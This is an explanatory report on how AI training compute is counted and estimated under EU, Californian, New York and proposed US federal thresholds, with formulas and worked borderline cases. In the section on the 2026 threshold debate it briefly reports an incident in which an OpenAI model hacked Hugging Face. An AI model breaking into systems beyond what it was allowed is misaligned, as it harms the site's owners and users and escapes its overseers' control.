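# Evidence for disputed estimates of AI training compute in enforcement

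## What training compute is and which rules depend on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have placed extra duties on developers whose training compute for a model exceeds a set number, called a threshold. A developer above the threshold may have to do things such as notify an authority, test for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, and estimates can differ by a factor of two or more depending on the method. The same model can therefore be above a threshold on one estimate and below it on another.

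### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeatedly running data through the model and changing its parameters in response. For a language model, the data is mostly text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar errors less likely.

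Training an AI model comes down to adding and multiplying numbers with a decimal point. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times larger. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train used five times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and half of California's threshold of 10^26.

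A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. Heim and Koessler's example is Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 chips for ten weeks, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 53,000. Real runs reach only part of the top speed, a share known as utilisation, so they need more chips to finish in the same time.

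Training also happens in stages. Pre-training is the long first run over a huge body of general data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt the model to particular tasks or styles of response. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. Every stage uses compute, and much legal argument can depend on which stages count toward the total.

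### Why lawmakers chose compute

The strongest practical reason to base rules on training compute is that developers can estimate it before a model exists. They must plan and pay for the training run in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. Heim and Koessler, who made the fullest early case for compute thresholds, add that the figure is inexpensive to calculate and rises with spending, which keeps small firms out of scope. They also consider the thresholds hard to dodge, since a developer that cuts compute to stay under one will usually end up with a weaker model.

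Training compute is also a rough indicator of a model's ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how accurately it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to come with broader competence. But better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

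Recent figures from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, show how loose the link between pre-training and capability can be. They compare models' scores on an index of general capability with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning raises ability without changing the pre-training loss. Loss and compute are different measures, but a rule based only on pre-training compute would miss much the same gains.

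For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, then testing those models to decide which safeguards they need.

### The thresholds and their status

As of December 2026 the main thresholds, in force, revoked and proposed, stand as follows.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose AI model | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
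| EU AI Act: systemic-risk model | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Same dates | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU guidelines: modified model | More than one third of the original model's training compute | Same dates | The modifier becomes a provider and must document its changes |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports |
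| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Notice to the government, security measures, results of safety tests |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | 10^26 operations | Bill; referred to committee July 2026 | Transparency and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger companies |
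| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP plus a revenue or spending test | Proposal, June 2026 | Risk testing, outside evaluation, public reports |

The three European figures differ in legal weight. The 10^25 presumption is in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The 10^23 and one-third figures come from guidelines that the European Commission acknowledges are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It treats 10^23, about the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model above that figure may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be versatile enough.

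The 10^25 figure creates a presumption, meaning a conclusion that the law draws unless the affected party shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Developers who publish their models under free and open-source licences can be exempt from the documentation duties below 10^25, but they lose that exemption above it, in addition to facing the other consequences of crossing the threshold. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

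Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider once its own work uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25. The company therefore needs the original developer's compute figure to know whether it has become a provider.

In the United States, only states have compute thresholds in force. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its duties can apply before a training run ends, because a "frontier developer" may be someone who has started a run and intends to use that much compute. A dispute could therefore be about planned compute as well as the final total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the purpose of SB 53, RAISE and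 a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, is transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures and tests and reporting serious incidents so that lawmakers can use what they learn to write more targeted rules later.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had used the same 10^26 figure. It also set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters with fast networking, at 10^20 operations per second, which applied to a company's machines regardless of the models it trained. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order showed that such reporting was at least administratively workable, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead.

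### The 2026 argument over the American threshold

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep the 10^26 threshold and, under federal law, require every developer above it to publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also write a public safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside verifier would assess them continuously. Two other provisions, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), make the compute figure matter more. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Act would displace state rules on the same subjects. Its stated targets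 are the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

The bill would let the regulator raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. Soon after its introduction, some defenders of open models worried that officials could move the thresholds against them. The newsletter writer thezvi recounts this objection with some impatience in *AI #179 Part 2*. Under the bill's text, officials could move the thresholds only in favour of developers of open models. The European Commission, by contrast, must adjust its threshold when technology requires it. A 2025 federal bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition that took effect only with Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

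The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill, which has sponsors from both parties, on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it was referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei was still calling for a federal law (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

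Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower threshold in its June framework, which would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review those criteria at least annually, and a threshold based on capability might follow as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

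David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, criticised the 10^25 figure on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that it would raise costs for smaller firms and independent developers, to the benefit of rich laboratories. His point about small firms is a weak objection to Anthropic's own text, because a company under both financial limits would have no duties, whatever the size of its model. It is a stronger objection to a bill that borrowed the compute figure but dropped the financial test.

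The two sides also disagree about how much compute companies use to train their models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If McCandlish is right about Claude, a 10^26 threshold misses models that its drafters surely meant to cover. McCandlish said that because regulation relies on that threshold, it did not cover an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sacks's figure of 10^27 could still be accurate for other companies, whose training compute Anthropic says it cannot see.

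There is also a case for raising the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. As long as training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including models well behind the best.

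Public debate has focused less on how to measure training compute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal law and found that the proposal covers the displacement of state laws in far more detail than the threshold definitions and measurement methods on which the rest depends.

### What a dispute can be about

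A developer and a regulator may agree on every fact about a training run and still disagree on what to count. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Pre-training alone is under the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the EU's measure of cumulative training compute includes the other activities, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote, but the EU and California chose to count more activities. What to count is a question of law, and the text of the rules is the best evidence on it.

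How much compute a training run used is a question of fact. The developer has logs, while an outsider may have only the model's apparent size, or a guess at how many chips ran and for how many weeks. Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method of measurement existed, but thought the details unimportant because training runs were growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable when tracking a trend, but a factor of two can decide the case for a single model near a legal threshold.

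Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the UK and the US all relied on developers' own reports and had no independent technical means of confirming them. Enforcement also has a short history, since the American order lasted fifteen months and the Commission's power to fine dates only from August 2026. Anyone contesting a figure now has to rely mostly on related evidence, including cases where a developer's later disclosure made it possible to check an outsider's estimate, court decisions on proof and expert evidence in other fields, and experiments in verifying training runs. How a court would apply those decisions to a contested FLOP count can only be inferred.

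Under EU law, a developer can also accept both the counting rule and the number but argue that its model should be exempt. In its notice to the Commission, the provider may argue that the model, despite its compute, does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it refuses, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waited for the answer before starting its safety work would already be in breach. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model does not provide for this argument. A developer over 10^26 would have to argue that its system is not a "foundation model", a term the bill limits to models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses.

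## What the law tells developers to count

The European Union has far more detailed counting rules than California or New York. Its rules are in Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), while each state statute covers counting in a sentence or two. No court appears to have ruled on any of this wording, so where it is unclear, a developer and a regulator can each still argue for the reading that suits them.

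### The Commission's general rule

The AI Act's threshold refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers activities intended to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. From this the Commission derives a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts. Because training methods vary widely and change fast, the Commission gives examples of what to include and leave out instead of a complete list.

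This broad measure applies to the 10^25 test for systemic-risk models. For the 10^23 general-purpose test, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates parameters. A developer that spends 9 × 10^22 FLOP on updates and 2 × 10^22 on generating its own training data is therefore under 10^23, although its total is 1.1 × 10^23.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, even after release, and expects the developer to keep monitoring its compute throughout. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through updates. Its developer could object that the recital covers only compute used "prior to deployment". The Commission's reading is probably the better one, since otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by releasing a model early and doing the rest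 of the training afterwards.

### Synthetic data and reused weights

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Generating it takes forward passes, which run data through a model to produce an output without changing the model's parameters. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute for the forward passes that generated the data, including data the developer discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

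Generating samples that are later discarded can take more compute than the training itself. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), which outside experts wrote for the Commission's research service, uses a rule of thumb that generating a token takes a third of the compute of training on one. By that rule, if the model generating the samples is the same size as the model being trained, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on the chosen 10.

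The compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That gives a developer near the threshold a reason to publish its own synthetic data, and Annex A.1 sets no date by which the data must be public. If a developer buys private synthetic data, the compute used to generate it counts, but only the seller knows how much was used.

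Developers also reuse weights, which are the trained values of a model's parameters. They may start a new model from an old one's weights, average several versions or merge different models. The Commission includes the compute that produced the weights going in. A developer that builds on its own earlier model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, therefore starts its count at 6 × 10^24. (A company that modifies someone else's model falls under the one-third rule.)

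The annex does not specify how to count compute when merged models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer makes two specialised versions of a base model that took 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train, uses another 1 × 10^24 on each, and merges them. Adding the two full histories gives 1.6 × 10^25, while counting the base once gives 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, which seems right, since it was trained only once.

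They are more lenient than the Commission about a harder case, in which a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one larger model. The Commission's rule would give a total of 10^26. They would count only the largest component's 10^25, arguing that combining models mostly pools their existing abilities. They concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

### What stays out

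Besides public synthetic data, the Commission gives five examples of compute that developers need not count:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), if they are purely diagnostic;
- exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments that help only through what people learn from them;
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another's outputs;
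- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning;
- the recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results that a computer can discard and calculate again to save memory.

A developer that scraps a whole batch of synthetic data as a failed experiment counts none of the compute used to generate it, but one that keeps a single sample in a hundred for training counts the compute for the entire batch. A regulator would need the developer's data-processing records to tell a failed experiment from discarded samples. The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" also limits the exclusion for research, because it does not fit cases where software passes the results of an experiment into the next training run with no person in between.

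The exclusion for parent models and reward models covers only their training. Running a parent model to produce private training data is synthetic data generation, so it appears to count. Running a reward model during reinforcement learning also seems to count under the general rule. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models that are run but not updated during training.

Annex A.1 does not mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, though generating them can take far more compute than the updates that follow. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 FLOP, about 500 times less, to train on it. They would count both, because the games depended on the program's skill at the time and would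 have been of little use for training another model. The Commission's general rule would also count both, since the games plainly contributed to the program's ability.

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the number of operations it can do per second. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore double its FLOP count using the same chips for the same time. Equal counting makes sense for a rule about capability because, as Erben and colleagues report, models with the same FLOP total perform almost equally well at different precisions.

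### California and New York

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The AI Act does not mention integer operations, which work on whole numbers. A company that trained a model largely in integer arithmetic could therefore argue in Europe that those steps do not count because they are not floating-point operations. The state laws leave no room for this argument, and the Commission's equal-counting rule only partly answers it, since its wording concerns "floating-point precision".

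Both statutes also require developers to add "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original training run. Neither defines "material", or mentions synthetic data, distillation, failed experiments or recomputation. The wording supports either reading of whether generating training data counts. A regulator could argue that it is part of the computing "for the original training run", and that a list introduced by "shall include" is not exhaustive. A developer could answer that the legislature named the extra activities it wanted to count and did not name data generation.

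The definitions also set separate tests for the model and the developer. If a small firm fine-tunes an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the model exceeds the threshold. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. The firm used only a small amount for fine-tuning, so the law probably does not cover it.

Because intended compute counts too, the best evidence in a dispute over an unfinished run would be the company's training plan, budget and chip reservations. The Commission applies a slightly different test, which is whether the developer can reasonably foresee that the model will cross the threshold. It expects developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. A company that sincerely hopes to stop at 9 × 10^24 but has scheduled enough chips for 1.3 × 10^25 would have a better case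 under the American wording than under the European.

The first version of New York's frontier AI law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, and also any model distilled from such a model, whatever its own training compute, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment dropped both the cost test and the distillation clause, so a distilled model must reach 10^26 through its own count to be covered. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

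New York and California can clarify their counting rules in different ways. The New York State Senate's text lets an office in the Department of Financial Services make regulations to implement the law, and these could presumably include a counting method. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommends changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

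### A borderline model

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model. Reinforcement learning takes another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 0.3 × 10^24 updates the parameters and 1.2 × 10^24 generates the model's attempts at tasks. The company also owns a larger parent model, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating private training text for the new model with the parent took 1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company kept a tenth of the text. The table adds these items one at a time.

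| Items counted | Total (FLOP) | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 8.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus parameter updates in reinforcement learning | 8.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus the model's attempts in reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus the synthetic text the company kept | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus the synthetic text it discarded | 1.05 × 10^25 | Above |
| Plus the parent model's training | 5.05 × 10^25 | Above |

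Under the Commission's guidelines the total is 1.05 × 10^25, because the discarded text counts and the parent's training does not. Without the discarded text, the model would be under the threshold. If the company published all the synthetic text, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24. Publishing only the tenth it kept might be enough, since the rule on discarded data applies when the model trained on private data. The 5% excess is also well within the 30% error that the Commission allows in developers' estimates.

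If every figure were ten times larger, the same model would be close to the American threshold of 10^26. Pre-training and reinforcement learning, which both statutes mention, would total 9.5 × 10^25. Generating the synthetic text would add 1 × 10^25, so the model would exceed the threshold only if that work counts as part of the training run. New York's original distillation clause would have covered the model either way, because its parent would be at 4 × 10^26, provided the parent's compute had cost over $100 million.

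Cases like this were unlikely when the EU drafted its threshold, because pre-training then took 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Much more compute now goes into reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of its compute budget for the reasoning model R1 on post-training. At 1%, the choice of what to count affects only models very close to the threshold, but at 20% it can decide the status of any model whose pre-training took between about 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

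### Proposals for a common standard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute in 2024. It appears to have been the only openly available set of guidelines on the subject before the Commission began its own. Like the Commission, the Forum counts all operations equally and leaves out recomputation, because repeating a calculation to save memory does not make the model more capable. It also leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model.

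The Frontier Model Forum's brief treats separately trained models as one model, with all their compute added together, if the developer trains the combination further. A chat model and a separate safety filter that only work side by side remain two models. The Commission's rule is broader and also covers merging or averaging weights without further training. The brief does not address synthetic data or distillation, which is a serious gap now that both use so much compute.

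Two of the Frontier Model Forum's other recommendations favour developers. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some small arithmetic steps. This is reasonable for a routine report, but a developer whose omissions came to just under 5% could report the invented model at about 9.98 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Forum also suggests that a developer with several versions of one underlying model should report only the best one in each six-month period. That would reduce paperwork, but a regulator would have to accept the developer's judgement of which version is best.

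Erben and colleagues propose a more general test, under which compute counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second condition covers a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning but not synthetic data that other models could reuse. They acknowledge that this exclusion is in tension with recital 111, which names synthetic data generation. The Commission followed the recital on this point.

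Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking minor activities in detail if these made up less than 20% of the total. This is generous, as the invented model shows. Its total is 9.5 × 10^24 without the reusable synthetic text, and about 16% of that is reinforcement learning. The developer could leave out the reinforcement learning too and declare 8 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues reply that compute thresholds work on the scale of tenfold differences. That is a fair defence of a screening tool, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular model is over the threshold. They would, however, let the regulator demand a full count of any technique it considers risky.

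In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft complained that there is no agreed method and argued that without a standard, developers' figures might not be comparable. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry in Berlin on 23 June 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Microsoft asked the EU to support international work on a standard and, in the meantime, to accept robust estimates if developers explained how they reached them. The final guidelines largely grant the interim request, since developers may choose their method but must document their assumptions.

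Microsoft also wanted the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. It argued that an entire synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute behind the part that does is technically infeasible. The Commission's 100-sample example largely resolves the second point, because a developer that counts everything it generated has nothing to isolate, though its total will be higher. The objection is stronger for a company that used one large synthetic dataset for several models, because Annex A.1 does not specify whether the full compute used to generate the dataset counts toward each model.

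According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission's April 2025 draft guidelines counted only activities that were part of training or fed directly into it, and excluded work done before the large pre-training run. The final guidelines use a wider test, contribution to capabilities, but exclude public synthetic data and failed experiments. A developer that planned a run using the draft could therefore have a lower figure in its files than the final guidelines would produce.

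No standards body appears to have published a method for counting training compute since. The closest document is ISO's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization*, published in June 2026, which covers ways to make training more efficient and how to compare them. A counting standard would carry legal weight in California, where the Department of Technology must take account of widely accepted national and international standards in its yearly review.

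## Estimates from a developer's own records

Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods for estimating training compute. An operation count uses the size of the model and the amount of training data, while a hardware-time estimate uses the number of chips and how long they ran. A developer has good inputs for both, so it can check one figure against the other.

### The operation count

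For many language models the operation count is one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processed during training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains how the 6 is derived.

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights. When a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. The forward pass therefore takes about 2 × P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters. The backward pass then works out how to change the weights. For each layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and on its inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Across all layers, each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as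 the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 × P operations, bringing the total to about 6 × P per token. Changing the weights adds almost nothing because developers do it only once per large batch (up to 16 million tokens for Meta's Llama 3).

The derivation counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Chips usually perform the pair as one instruction, and some measuring tools count it as one. Chip makers' speed figures normally count it as two, as does the Commission's formula. A developer that copied its total from a tool that counts the pair as one could report half its actual compute without making an arithmetic error.

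D counts every token the model processes in training, including repeats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists 13.7 trillion different tokens but 23.8 trillion tokens processed, because the model saw much of the data more than once. Using the size of the dataset as D would make D 42% too low.

### Where the formula fails

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. Each token uses 23.4 billion of the model's 501.3 billion parameters. An estimate of pre-training compute has to use these active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would give 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times too high and well over the EU's 10^25 threshold. In the formula in the Commission's annex, P is the total number of parameters, but the annex offers the formula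 only for "some dense" models, in which every token uses every parameter. Someone who missed the word "dense" could accuse Reflection of a breach based on the higher estimate.

Long sequences cause a less obvious error. In the part of a model called attention, the chip compares each token with other tokens in the sequence, so the work grows with the length of the sequence while the number of parameters stays the same. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a fuller formula for the operations per token:

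6 × (P − E) + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

E is the number of parameters in the input embedding, a lookup table that takes no arithmetic. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the fuller formula gives 57.9 billion operations per token, 20% more than the simple formula's 48.2 billion. The fuller count is probably a little too high, since it includes comparisons with later tokens, which a language model ignores. If the same model trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens, the fuller count would be about five times the simple one.

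The Commission's test for when the simple formula is safe does not identify models for which attention adds substantially to the compute. Footnote 13 of the guidelines treats a model as large enough if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. For 8,192 tokens, that threshold is 683. Any language model likely to be in dispute has more parameters than that, including the 8-billion-parameter model for which attention makes up 22% of the fuller count. The footnote was probably meant to refer to the model's width. A width of 4,096 is only six times 683, so the test would have suggested that the attention term is not negligible.

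The size of the error depends on the model's design. Reflection puts attention's comparisons at about 2% of Beam's pre-training operations, mainly because most of Beam's layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens. *ForgeTrain* (2026) gives shares of 19% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 27% for one with 130 million.

The formula also covers only tokens the model trains on. Generated tokens need a separate count, at about 2 × P operations each. Image models often apply the same weights many times to different parts of a picture, so an estimate based on the number of parameters is too low. Epoch AI's more general rule uses the number of connections in the network instead.

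A developer can avoid most of these problems by measuring its training compute directly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) measured the operations in one training step with the counting tool in PyTorch, a standard software library for training models. Multiplying such a measurement by the number of steps gives the total. But Epoch AI warns that such tools can overcount or undercount, and that some skip operations they do not recognise. As a precaution, the developers of *ForgeTrain* added up the operations of each part of the model by hand and checked that the result matched their software's figure before relying on either.

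### The hardware-time estimate

The Commission's other formula is

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. N and L are often combined as chip-hours.

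Every input except utilisation (U) is easy to find in a company's records. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers operation counts for this reason and puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. Few developers publish their utilisation, and Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models when it studied the growth of training compute. The Commission's worked examples use 50%.

The table below applies both formulas to three models whose developers published enough information. The hardware-time column uses the Commission's 50% utilisation figure. The last column shows the utilisation that would make the two estimates equal.

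| Model | Operation count (FLOP) | Hardware-time estimate at 50% (FLOP) | Utilisation implied by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Beam, pre-training only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 5% |

### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. The fuller formula gives about 8% more.

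Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The training count is about 3.8 × 10^25, or 35% of that. An estimate that assumed 50% would be 5.5 × 10^25, which is 45% too high.

Both figures are above the EU threshold and below the American one, so the difference doesn't change this model's status. For a run one fifth the size, the count would be below the EU threshold, at 7.6 × 10^24, and the hardware-time estimate would be above it, at 1.1 × 10^25. The difference also affects when companies that modify Llama become providers under the EU's one-third rule. The threshold for their modification is about 1.3 × 10^25 based on the count and 1.8 × 10^25 based on the hardware-time estimate.

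Figures in Meta's paper largely explain the 35%. Meta's engineers measured chips running at 38–43% of peak speed while the model was training, depending on the number of chips and the length of the sequences. Over 54 days they recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and estimated that useful training took up just over 90% of elapsed time. Running at 41% of peak speed for 90% of the time gives 37%. The remaining two percentage points may come from later training stages, if the card's hours include them.

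### What utilisation has to mean

The annex calls U "GPU utilisation". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of chip developers use for training, and monitoring software commonly uses the same term for the share of recent time in which a chip was running any program at all. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can show close to 100%. If Meta's chips had shown 95% and someone had used that figure for U, the formula would have given 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold and almost three times the operation count.

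The formula uses the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in training, which engineers usually call model FLOP utilisation. They multiply the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then divide by the chip's peak speed. For an early Llama model with 65 billion parameters, Meta reported 380 tokens per second on each A100 chip. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is 148 trillion operations per second, or 47% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49% for the same run.

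This measure already contains the operation count, so a hardware-time estimate that uses it is not fully independent of an estimate made by counting operations. Multiplying the measure by the number of chips, the time and the peak speed gives the operations per token times the number of tokens. Agreement between the two methods is therefore good evidence that the hours and token totals are right, but it does not test the figure for operations per token. If a developer left attention out of that figure, both estimates would omit it.

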